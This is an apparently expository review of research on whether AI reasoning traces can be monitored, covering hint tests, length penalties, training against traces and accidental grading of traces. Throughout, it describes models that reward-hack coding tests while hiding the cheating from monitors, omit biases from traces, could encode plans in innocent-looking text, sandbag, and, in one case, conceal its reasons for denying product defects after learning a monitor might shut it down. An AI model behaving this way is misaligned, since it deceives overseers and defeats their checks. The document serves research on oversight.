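Training may have taught models to appear independent of hints. Young searched private traces and final answers for words that refer to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the traces and none of the answers. Answers are shorter than traces and generally omit more, so the gap doesn't prove that models conceal hints, but it is consistent with the finding that models edit what they write for readers. If they also edit their traces this way to some extent, that could explain why some traces don't mention the hint.

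Saving words is a less convincing explanation for why models leave out the hint. Chen and colleagues found that traces omitting the hint were longer on average than those acknowledging it, perhaps because the model used the extra words to build a case for the hinted answer. Across the 12 models Young studied, trace length was not consistently related to faithfulness.

Chance can't explain most of the omissions either. Models often fail to acknowledge hints that point to a wrong answer, and a second attempt without the hint would be unlikely to produce that particular wrong answer. Chance does badly distort scores for correct hints, because a model may reach the correct answer on a second attempt without using the hint.

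Zaman and Srivastava raise a more basic objection, that the test measures the wrong thing. Any explanation in words leaves out most of what happens inside a network, so a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than false. They tested small models on general-knowledge and science questions, and at first at least 80% of the relevant traces didn't mention the hint. They then sampled many traces per question and calculated the probability that at least one would mention it. With 16 samples, this probability rose to nearly 90% for the professor hint in Google's Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% in the two Llama models. Extra samples made little difference for the metadata and black-square hints.

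This is weaker support than it seems. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but an overseer who reads one trace would usually see no mention of it.

In their other, more revealing experiment, they took traces that models had written after seeing a hint but that never mentioned it, and gave them back to the models with the original, unhinted question. With the professor hint, this made the hinted answer more likely in all three small models, so the traces carried part of the hint's influence. However, their automatic judge caught only 31% of the mentions that people found, so some of these traces may have mentioned the hint.

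If the finding holds, a model can rely on its trace to produce an answer even when the trace is unfaithful. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write three arguments for B and none for C. Later tokens build on those arguments, so the trace helps produce the answer, but it doesn't record that the professor's opinion slanted them. This explains why an editing test can show that a model relies on its trace while a hint test shows that the same trace omits the real cause.

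### Influences that leave nothing to store

METR expects traces to reveal little about simple influences, such as a bias for or against a protected group when a model screens job applicants, a slight change in behaviour during tests, or a tendency to agree with the user. None of these requires an intermediate result. A model comparing two applicants might accurately list their qualifications and experience while a preference for one name affects how much weight it gives each item. A monitor reading that trace would find nothing wrong.

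An overseer can look for this kind of bias without relying on the trace by using the first half of the hint test. Changing only the name on many applications and comparing the decisions would reveal the preference even if the model never mentions it. But the overseer has to suspect already that names matter. A trace is most valuable for revealing influences that nobody thought to test for, but it is most likely to leave out simple biases.

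Like Korbak and colleagues, METR expects much of the worst misbehaviour to involve written reasoning. But a trace can include the steps without the motive, just as the arithmetic appeared without the clue. If a trace says "delete the old log, then restart", the model may be tidying up or hiding evidence. A model that uses its trace as working memory has a reason to write down which file to delete, but not its motive for deleting it.

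METR suggests making misbehaviour harder, so that it needs more written reasoning. A model may be able to tell a single lie within one forward pass. But if an overseer questions two copies separately, both have to tell the same lie, and each may need to write out its reasoning to work out what the other will answer.

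## Shorter reasoning and length penalties

Setting tasks that force a model to write more conflicts with the commercial pressure to keep traces short, because every token takes time and costs money. One way to shorten traces is to ask a trained model to reason less on a given task, usually through a setting called reasoning effort, without changing the network. Another is to reward short traces during training, which changes the network and so may change what the model writes as well as how much.

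### Turning down the effort

OpenAI's December 2025 study *Monitoring Monitorability* measured how reasoning effort affects what an overseer can learn. It used 13 evaluations of three kinds, in 24 environments. Intervention evaluations change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the trace why the model's behaviour changed. Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify which solution the model used. Outcome-property evaluations require the monitor to predict something researchers can check separately, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

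The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Multiplying penalizes monitors that do well on one share and badly on the other. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging the two shares would give it 0.5. A monitor that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25. METR's monitor for clue use would score about 0.96.

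In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an extra correction for chance that intervention evaluations need. They run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 12 times without the hint and 18 times with it. Only about 6 of the 18 answers are due to the hint, so a monitor shouldn't find evidence of the hint's influence in all 18.

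Even if the hint has no effect, chance will make it look effective on many problems. The original method kept those problems, and this caused a false alarm. Late in one of OpenAI's training runs, the model had largely stopped sandbagging on a test of that behavior. Monitorability seemed to drop because the monitor was looking for evidence of something that hadn't happened. The corrected method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem counts and the other 40% to calculate the score. It classes those late results as too unreliable to report.

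OpenAI's main finding was that models are easier to monitor when they reason for longer. Chen and colleagues found that traces omitting a hint were longer than those acknowledging it. Both can be true, because Chen and colleagues compared traces that a model wrote under the same conditions, whereas OpenAI compared different amounts of reasoning effort. A model may write at length when it is justifying a hinted answer and still reveal more, on average, when it is allowed to reason for longer.

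Both the storage role and the communication role predict OpenAI's result, because longer reasoning puts more intermediate results into the text and a longer explanation includes more information. The result is evidence mainly against the extra-computation role, since additional tokens that only provided processing time would give a monitor no information.

A shorter trace isn't always harder to monitor, though. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace isn't completely faithful to the calculation, but a monitor that can fill in the missing fact can still follow it. Leaving words out makes a trace harder to monitor when they held something the monitor couldn't supply.

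OpenAI also found a way to recover some of the information that a short trace leaves out. After a model answered, the researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint meaningfully, with the original trace still in its context. This made four of OpenAI's reasoning models easier to monitor, especially at low reasoning effort. The new trace that the model wrote before replying was more useful to the monitor than the reply, which fits the earlier evidence that models are more candid in private reasoning.

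In a follow-up trace, the model might report a real influence that it hadn't mentioned, or it might reread its own work and infer a plausible cause, as the shoppers did with the stockings. Either way, the monitor's improved score shows that the new traces are informative on average.

### A small model that writes more

Developers who want a cheaper answer can also choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a small one that reasons at length. To compare these options, OpenAI pretrained a family of models using amounts of compute that spanned a hundredfold range. The larger models were deeper and wider. OpenAI then trained all the models with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks.

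A large model at low reasoning effort could often be replaced with a smaller model at higher effort that was about as capable and easier to monitor. The smaller model would use more computation. Running the large model with that much computation would give slightly better performance, but it would be harder to monitor than the smaller one. OpenAI calls what is given up by choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax".

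This result is better evidence for storage than the finding about length is. The larger models apparently held more of the work internally. If the reasoning were a message, its length shouldn't depend on the size of the network.

However, OpenAI trained each size only once, and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the tradeoff might differ on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) strengthens the case by showing that models which predict text better after pretraining can also solve more problems without a reasoning trace. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

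### How a length penalty works

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used a reward that gives correct answers more credit when they are short:

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. z measures the attempt's length relative to the lengths of the model's other correct attempts at the same problem. It is the attempt's length minus the average of those lengths, divided by their standard deviation. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps z to between 0 and 1, so that one extremely long attempt can't dominate. The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set the strength of the penalty.

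Suppose a model solves a problem three times, in 400, 600 and 800 tokens, and α is 0.4. The average length is 600 and the standard deviation is about 163.

| Tokens | z | σ(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −1.22 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 600 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 800 | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

A correct answer always gets a reward above 1 − α (0.6 here) and a wrong one gets zero, so the model never gains by cutting its reasoning so far that it answers incorrectly. The formula only compares attempts at the same problem, so it doesn't penalize the model for using more tokens on a competition problem than on a school exercise.

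During training, Arora and Zanette compared each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others. In the example, the 400-token attempt is 0.16 above that average and the 800-token attempt is 0.16 below it, so training makes the short one more likely and the long one less likely. If the model makes a fourth attempt and gets it wrong, the average for the attempts other than the 800-token one becomes (0.91 + 0.80 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.57. The 800-token attempt's reward of 0.69 is now above that average, so training makes it more likely despite its length. The penalty therefore has the most effect on problems that the model nearly always solves.

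Arora and Zanette's results show the same pattern. With α at 0.2, a seven-billion-parameter model used 83% fewer tokens on the school math problems in GSM8K but only 27% fewer on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. They offer another explanation, that models waste more tokens on easy problems. For example, the model wrote over a page to answer 1 + 1 before the training.

Larger cuts on easy problems are what we would expect if reasoning tokens store intermediate results, since easy problems have fewer results to write down. People in the reminder experiments also offloaded less when they had less to remember. But the arithmetic above would produce some of this pattern whatever the tokens were for, so the pattern is only modest evidence that they are used for storage.

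### When the penalty is stronger than it looks

Seemingly minor choices in training can matter more than α. Many training methods divide each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards. If every attempt is correct, this cancels α. With α at 0.04, the rewards in the example would be about 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, but after the division they would push the model towards brevity as hard as before. When Arora and Zanette divided by the standard deviation, the traces shrank too quickly and accuracy dropped sharply.

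Traces became shorter on two mathematics tests even with α at zero. Arora and Zanette attributed this to popular training software that adjusts the training signal for response length. When they removed the adjustment, the length stopped changing. A developer may therefore put pressure on the trace without intending to.

The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two more elaborate penalties. Su and Cardie's changes in strength with the model's current accuracy, and Aggarwal and Welleck's trains the model to meet a length stated in the prompt. But in *DLER* (2025), Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that poor training methods, not simple penalties, cause the loss of accuracy. They used the simplest penalty, which cuts off responses that run too long. With better training, this penalty shortened outputs by more than 70% and gave higher accuracy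 than all the earlier methods they compared.

If a model can produce that much less reasoning text without performing worse, it didn't need most of the original text. The unneeded text may be habit, so it isn't necessarily a message to a reader.

### What a model cuts first

Arora and Zanette counted phrases that signal three habits in their model's solutions to mathematics problems. Words such as "check" and "confirm" signalled verification, "wait" and "actually" signalled backtracking, and "alternatively" signalled exploring another approach. The average counts per solution are below.

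| Strength of penalty (α) | Verification | Backtracking | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.6 | 19.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 2.1 |

A shorter text contains fewer of most things, so raw counts exaggerate the change. With α at 0.1, a fairly mild penalty, solutions shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,600. Only backtracking fell faster than length, from about 4.8 phrases per 1,000 tokens to 3.8. Verification stayed close to 1.2 per 1,000 tokens, and exploration rose from 1.6 to 2.0.

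In early 2026, two researchers applied nearly the same penalty to two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, and also saw the word "wait" become rarer per token during training. They found that a model's longest correct attempt at a problem tended to contain "wait" more often per token than its shortest, which explains why a length penalty would discourage the word.

The results lean towards the storage view, which predicts that a model drops explanation and repetition before the figures that later steps need. Models mostly cut reconsideration, and Arora and Zanette describe the shorter traces as less wordy but the same in content. With α at 0.1, accuracy on these problems fell by only 2.2%.

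But counting phrases can't show whether the intermediate values were kept. A better test would be to mark those values in each solution, as Zhu and colleagues did for multiplication, and count how many remain as the penalty increases.

### Shortcuts on other tasks

The two researchers also tested Qwen3-4B outside mathematics. In one task, they gave it a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before training, it was right in 94% of attempts, because it recited the text and checked each word. After training with α at 0.4, it was right in 84%. In half of the failures, it had considered the text a paragraph at a time and found no errors.

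With 100 attempts per model, a gap of 10 percentage points is about 2.3 standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance. But this was one of only two tasks studied closely, so the gap is weak evidence for a general result.

The recitation seems to have been necessary. It brought each word back to the end of the text, where the model could examine it, so it was more like looking again at the coloured blocks than keeping a running total. Yet the penalty removed it in some attempts. The training had rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct, but it had tested this only on mathematics. On the spelling task, the model continued to shorten its reasoning, which had done little harm elsewhere.

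People in Gray and Fu's video-recorder experiment made a similar trade when they relied on memory to save a click. Asking the trained model to work step by step was enough to make it check every word again.

Someone reading the trace could have noticed the paragraph-by-paragraph approach, but a monitor couldn't see the shortcut that the other task produced. In that task, the model had to move one function out of a larger block of code and return all the revised code. After stronger training, with α raised from 0.4 to 0.6, its success rate dropped sharply on two of the problems. It often made the required change and then stopped, leaving out later functions that it should have copied word for word.

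The model was leaving out text that it only had to copy, while still making the changes that required some thought. Reordering the code so that one of the later functions also needed a change restored performance completely, so the length of the answers alone does not explain the omissions.

An automatic judge found no sign of this choice in the traces. That makes sense if the trace is storage, because stopping early doesn't require storing an intermediate result. The penalty also counted tokens in the answer, so it directly encouraged omitting code there, and the trace didn't need to play any part. An overseer would have to compare the returned code with the original to catch this kind of shortcut.

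### Why studies disagree about faithfulness

Shorter traces might mention hints less often. Arora and Zanette tested this on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions with the Stanford professor hint. They counted a trace as faithful if it contained a word such as "Stanford" or "Professor".

| Model | Share of switched answers whose trace mentions the hint |
|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 62.2% |
| α = 0.05 | 58.3% |
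| α = 0.1 | 48.0% |
| α = 0.2 | 51.8% |
| α = 0.4 | 51.5% |
| Similar model without reasoning training | 30.1% |

The penalized models mentioned the hint less often than the original model, but still far more often than the non-reasoning model. A fairly mild penalty gave the lowest score, so mentions don't decline steadily as the penalty increases.

The two researchers who trained Qwen3-4B found instead that faithfulness rose roughly in line with the reduction in length. This held for Qwen3-4B, the Nemotron model and Arora and Zanette's seven-billion-parameter model. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect of length penalties.

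Different scoring methods explain much of the conflict between the first two results. Arora and Zanette counted mentions of the hint, much like Young's lenient method. The 2026 experiment used an AI judge that, like Young's strict method, required the model to say it relied on the hint. The researchers applied both methods to the models Arora and Zanette had trained. Counting mentions roughly reproduced the original scores for all but one model, but when they counted stated reliance, the scores rose as the penalty grew stronger.

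After training, traces can mention a hint less often but admit relying on it more often. Suppose that before training, 62 of 100 traces mention the professor and 20 of those admit relying on the suggestion. After training, 52 might mention the professor and 30 of those admit relying on the suggestion. An overseer who uses mentions as a warning to rerun the question without the hint would then get fewer warnings, but one who wants to know why the model chose its answer would find out more often.

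Moving the hint between the start, middle and end of the prompt also changed how often models mentioned it, so scores from different studies are hard to compare even when the hint has the same wording. The researchers had to try several positions before they could reproduce the original scores. They put the hint in the middle for most of their own tests, partly because it changed the most answers there.

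The studies also used different models and compressed their reasoning by different amounts. The 2026 experiment shortened Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length, and much more compression would have damaged the model's abilities. Faithfulness can't keep rising as traces get shorter, because an empty trace contains no acknowledgements. For every version of Qwen3-4B, faithfulness was highest for traces of intermediate length. A length penalty might therefore improve the score of a model whose traces are too long, but lower it if the traces become shorter than that intermediate range.

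MacDermott and colleagues instead tested whether a monitor could use the reasoning to predict a hidden fact about the task, and they accounted for differences in accuracy. METR's results show that a monitor can do well on traces that never acknowledge a clue, so an unchanged monitor score is compatible with either trend in acknowledgement. Compression did make one of the models studied in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) harder to monitor, although further training partly reversed this.

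### What the rise in stated reliance might mean

The change in trace length explains only part of the rise in faithfulness. Shorter traces may already have been more faithful, and the penalty made the model write more of them. But when the researchers compared traces of the same length before and after training, the penalized models were still more likely to admit relying on the hint. On the most heavily penalized version of Qwen3-4B, the change in length could account for only about 41% of the increase.

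They also asked each model afterwards whether the hint had been a significant factor. To cancel out any tendency to say yes, they asked again with the question reversed. The penalized model more often reported using the hint, even when both models were given the same trace from the original model. The change therefore affected both what the model wrote while reasoning and how it described its reasoning afterwards.

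The researchers had no convincing explanation. Perhaps a model under pressure to be brief stops writing elaborate arguments for an answer it has taken from the professor, since "The professor says B, so B" is shorter. That would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that unfaithful traces were longer, but it wouldn't explain the higher rate of admissions about someone else's trace.

These results only partly fit a pure storage account, which predicts that mentions of such a simple hint should be among the first things cut. Bare mentions did fall, but statements of relying on the hint rose. That rise seems closer to the communication account's prediction that a shortened message keeps the main reason. The training problems were mathematics without hints, so the penalty can't have directly rewarded admitting reliance on a hint.

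All the models in these two studies had eight billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may respond differently, particularly if their developers have already trained them to write concisely.

### Putting information in the input instead

If a trace is working memory, putting some of its contents in the prompt should make up for shortening it, because the network reads the prompt and the trace in the same way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a prompt that asks for very brief drafts of each step. The network stayed the same, as it does when someone turns down the effort.

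They then gave the model notes from similar problems it had already solved, none of which were test problems. The notes summarized details such as the type of problem, its main constraints and the strategy that worked. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, with the average number of tokens it wrote in brackets.

| Test | Full reasoning | Brief drafts | Brief drafts with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
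| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 91.4% (299) | 67.9% (51) | 89.3% (187) |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 72.8% (569) | 43.0% (100) | 71.0% (460) |
| Complex reasoning (BBH) | 60.8% (321) | 41.0% (46) | 70.5% (143) |
| Science questions (MMLU) | 62.1% (453) | 60.4% (48) | 67.0% (277) |

Brief drafts lowered scores by more than 20 points on the mathematics tests but by less than 2 on the science questions, even though the science traces shrank by almost 90%. We would expect this difference if reasoning tokens serve as working memory, because such science questions often depend on recalling facts, and a model that can recall a fact within one forward pass has little to store.

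The notes recovered nearly all the lost accuracy in mathematics, but the model also wrote much more when it had them. On GSM8K, its traces grew from 51 tokens to 187, so some of the recovery may have come from the extra writing. The notes may have led the model to write out steps it had skipped in the brief drafts.

Results from stronger models separate the two effects a little better. On AIME 2024, notes raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 55.0% to 61.7%, while its output length barely changed. But asking for brief drafts hadn't lowered its accuracy, so the notes provided new help rather than making up for a loss.

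Zhang and colleagues also varied how they chose the notes. On 500 problems from MATH, accuracy was 43.0% without notes, 50.2% with randomly chosen ones and 56.2% with the best-matched ones, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on finding a relevant note. Any worked-out approach to a mathematics problem seems to have helped, perhaps by making the model more methodical.

The notes helped more when the trace was more compressed, which is the best evidence that they replace missing information. Zhang and colleagues combined the notes with TokenSkip, which trains models to leave out less important tokens. On GSM8K, notes added 17.5 percentage points at a compression ratio of 0.1 and 8.8 points at a ratio of 0.4, where the traces kept more of their content. The gain at 0.1 may be larger partly because a model with a lower score has more room to improve.

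The notes supplied a method. They came from other problems, so they can't have supplied the intermediate results for a new one. In one example, a model with a brief draft added up a number of cards correctly but then gave the total as its answer without subtracting. A note with the pattern "total, part, left" provided the missing reminder of what to do next, and the model finished the problem.

This complicates the prediction that a model using its trace as storage will keep only the numbers. Zhu and colleagues could remove the words from their multiplication traces without hurting performance, but they had trained the model on a single fixed procedure. On varied problems, a model may need to store its plan too. That would help an overseer, since a plan usually reveals more about a model's aims than numbers do.

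Developers have a reason to move the plan into notes in the prompt, because Zhang and colleagues found that writing one token took as long as reading between 15 and 87 tokens of input. The notes are ordinary text that people can read, unlike the internal states at Aichberger and Hochreiter's memory blocks. But a monitor given only the reasoning trace might find a few lines of arithmetic without the strategy behind them, so it would need the notes as well.

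## Training that rewards or penalizes what the trace says

A length penalty changes the content of reasoning tokens only as a side effect, but developers can also reward or penalize that content directly. For example, it seems natural to penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it planning to cheat.

### Penalizing traces that reveal cheating

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that sometimes cheated on coding tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests, a behavior called reward hacking. A monitor that read the traces caught more of the cheating than one that saw only actions and outputs. But when the researchers trained models with a penalty for traces that revealed cheating, the models could learn to keep cheating while revealing less of it.

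Bakker and Anwar, a separate team, produced an extreme case with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it to write short Python programs, with a reward that favoured passing visible tests without alerting a monitor. They used hidden tests to check which programs worked, and picked a version of the model that often cheated and concealed it. This version cheated in 86.3% of its attempts, and the monitor flagged only 1.4% of the cheating programs. It flagged 2.9% of the others, so a flagged program was slightly less likely to be cheating than an unflagged one.

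The model could hide its cheating this thoroughly because the cheating was easy. If a visible test expects the program to turn 4 into 8, the model can write a program that returns 8 whenever it receives 4. The expected result is in the prompt, so the trace doesn't have to contain it. The traces often described a general solution while the program just contained the answers to the tests. A sentence such as "I'll just return the expected values" would only have been commentary, so the model could leave it out and still cheat.

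A penalty should work differently on text that the model needs for its reasoning. Suppose the cheat depended on a number that the model had to work out, like the number of characters in METR's Latin phrase (54). If training penalized every trace that contained the count, the model would have to give up the cheat, get more answers wrong or find a substitute for the count. In principle, training can teach a model to encode what it needs in text that looks innocent.

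In an appendix to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt similarly guesses that training against traces mostly removes reasoning the model didn't need to write, and does less to help it think without writing. If so, stated motives and admissions would disappear from traces first, while the reasoning needed for difficult plans would remain longer.

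### Flawed rewards on the answer alone

A model can learn to misbehave without mentioning it even when no reward or penalty applies to the trace. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open-weight models on three tasks. They trained each model on the same prompts, once with a reward that matched the instructions and once with a flawed reward that favoured something else.

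| Task in the prompt | What the flawed reward favoured |
|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Score two responses that people liked equally | Preferring the one from Google's Gemini to the one from Claude |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests but not all |

The models with flawed rewards did what the rewards favoured in 87% of attempts, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor reading their traces flagged only 18% of those cases. On the first task, some answers were three times the word limit, although their traces discussed staying within it. In some of the coding runs, the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

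*Do models say what they learn?* describes a similar result for a seven-billion-parameter model that decided loan applications. The model learned the simple biases that training rewarded, such as approving every Canadian, but rarely gave nationality as a reason. Like a trivial hint, nationality is in the prompt, and the model can use it without working anything out.

Yan and Hewitt also gave the traces to the original models, which had never been trained with the flawed reward, and had them write the answers. On the word-limit task, these models exceeded the limit about as often with ordinary traces as with traces that openly stated the aim of exceeding it. The ordinary traces listed many topics to cover, which gave the models a usable plan for an overlong answer without showing an overseer the aim of breaking the limit.

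Korbak and colleagues warned that feedback on answers can also change traces, an effect called spillover. If training penalizes answers that mention a topic, the network may learn to avoid the topic everywhere, including in its traces. Drori and colleagues reported in 2025 that supervising only outputs can obscure the trace, and Hadida and colleagues later found that the effect can carry over to tasks not used in training.

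Greenblatt suspects that spillover is the main reason Anthropic's models seem to put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do. Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the visible output, so they may not distinguish sharply between the trace and the output, and training pressure on one would then affect the other. This is a guess, since outsiders can't inspect the training.

### Graders that saw the trace by mistake

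Several developers try to keep traces out of the reward but haven't always succeeded. According to Redwood Research, a technical error at Anthropic exposed traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

Checking 100 random episodes would easily have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 are sound is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.01% are faulty, the same check would miss the fault 99% of the time. Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that changes only the trace in an episode and checks whether the reward changes, which would suit rare faults better.

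OpenAI built a system to detect accidental grading of reasoning traces during RL and found that some of its graders had seen traces. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's argument that this did little harm. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.

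The reviewer largely agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would have caused. But the evidence can't rule out a narrow effect. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, that would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 in every million attempts. Over a large training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the wish, and the monitorability score wouldn't change, because it measures other things.

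The reviewer put the chance of this at perhaps 3%. If it did happen, the trace would probably still reveal most attempts to do damage, since a harmful plan might need written steps, but the overseer would have lost an early sign that the model had unintended goals. OpenAI also ran experiments in which deliberate pressure on traces failed to change them. Nearly all of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model. The results are reassuring about the properties they measured, such as how confident a trace sounds, but pressure may affect rare admissions differently. The reviewer considered it very plausible that spillover matters more than these accidents.

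### What ordinary training does

Training can make the trace more informative when rewards are sound and nobody grades the trace. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026), presented at ICML, followed two small reasoning models through 800 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy and format. The main measures of monitorability were hint tests and an OpenAI-style score from 0 to 1.

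| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain in monitorability came early in training, though the table exaggerates this somewhat because the researchers took the best score from the first 300 steps and measured later progress from that peak. The gains depended heavily on the training data. Instruction-following tasks, which require the model to satisfy explicit constraints, helped most, even when the researchers added them after other training. Models that got better at the tasks did not reliably become easier to monitor.

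If traces became more informative because answers relied on them more, that would support the storage role. Xiong and colleagues found little sign of this. As monitorability rose, the model tended to attend less to the trace and more to the question while writing its answer. They warn that such a trace might be a plausible rationalization. However, they also rewrote the ends of traces and checked whether the answers followed. On most tasks, the larger model's answers followed the rewritten traces more as its monitorability rose. The smaller model's results were less consistent.

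Monitorability was also lower on harder test problems, although the depth argument might lead us to expect more written reasoning as problems get harder. The hints stayed easy even when the problems were hard, so a model that can't solve a large logic puzzle has more reason to use a hint but no greater need to write it down.

### Reasoning that outlasts its use

A trace may also contain text that appeared in successful attempts earlier in training but no longer serves a function. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* calls this vestigial reasoning and illustrates it with the loan task. Early in training, some traces might happen to discuss an applicant's income before a correct decision. The reward strengthens every token in a successful attempt, including the ones about income. If the network later learns to decide from nationality within a forward pass, the reward does nothing to remove the discussion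 of income.

This would explain how DLER could cut outputs by more than 70% without losing accuracy. But a length penalty should delete text that contributes nothing, so vestigial reasoning would be common mainly in models trained without one, or on inputs unlike those in training.

Another objection is that the text may still affect the answer. In a discussion of *do models say what they learn*, a commenter addresses experiments in which researchers swap one trace for another and the decision tends to follow the new one. The commenter suggests that the model decides before it starts writing, then uses the trace as a "convenient, currently reliable cache" of the decision. On that view, an editing test would correctly show that the answer depends on the trace, but the reasons in the trace needn't have produced the decision. The model could also learn to do without the stored copy if the trace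 became unreliable.

### Rewarding a trace for predicting the output

Bakker and Anwar's *Monitorability Is Trainable* reverses the experiment with the penalty. Instead of penalizing what a trace reveals, they reward it for carrying information about the output that follows. They measure this with mutual information, which is the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

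I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

Here X is the prompt, Z the trace and O the output. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

Suppose a model responds to a certain prompt with an honest program half the time and a cheating one half the time. Someone who knows only the prompt has 1 bit of uncertainty about which kind the model will write. If the trace always shows which kind will follow, reading it removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information between the trace and the kind of program is 1 bit. If the model writes the same trace before both kinds, the mutual information is 0. If the trace points to the right kind 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

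In practice there are far more than two possible outputs, so the researchers estimate the quantity from a group of attempts at the same prompt. They divide an output's probability after its own trace by its average probability after all the traces in the group. The reward is the logarithm of this ratio, divided by the length of the output. Suppose there are two attempts, and one output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is the logarithm of 0.9 ÷ 0.5, which is 0.85 bits, before dividing by length. If both traces make the output equally probable, the reward is zero.

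No monitor takes part, so the model has no particular monitor to fool. But the model itself reads the trace, so it could earn the full reward with a code that nobody else understands, such as writing "blue" before every cheating program and "green" before every honest one. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by the same team, showed that mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to succeed.

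The researchers penalize the model more the further its output after a given trace drifts from what the original model would have written after the same trace. "Blue" has no special meaning for the original model, so using it as a code incurs a penalty. This discourages new codes but does not rule them out. The training also ignores differences among the most informative quarter of traces, so that it concentrates on improving the others.

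### Repairing three damaged models

The researchers first tested the method on three models whose traces had become less informative, each for a different reason. One was GPT-OSS-120B, which had been trained with a length penalty. A judge rated its traces from 0 to 4 for how complete and readable they were, and on difficult science questions the penalty had lowered the average from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the savings in tokens. It recovered 42% on a broader exam and 24% on competition mathematics, well short of the "most or all" that the paper's abstract reports across the three models. For this model, simply rewarding longer traces worked about as well.

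The second was the cheating Python model, and the third was a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects. The third model's training documents described a monitor that read its reasoning and might have it shut down. The model began to hide its reasons for the denials, even though no document showed it how. The table compares the new training with a control that rewarded every extra token in the trace.

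| | Damaged model | After the new training | After rewarding length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Programs that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating programs flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Other programs flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Support replies that deny a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% | 15.8% |
| Denials flagged | 39.5% | 93.1% | 38.8% |

Extra length did little to improve detection for either model. The length reward reduced denials, but mainly because the support model refused to answer in about two-thirds of cases.

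After the new training, the monitor missed less cheating, mostly because the model cheated less. In 1,000 attempts, the damaged Python model would cheat about 863 times before this training, and the monitor would miss about 851 of those. Afterwards, it would cheat about 266 times and the monitor would miss about 167. Bakker and Anwar call this change in behaviour replacement, because the model moves to a different trace and a different output. They contrast it with revelation, where the model behaves as before but the trace now exposes it. Their reward is not designed to favour either.

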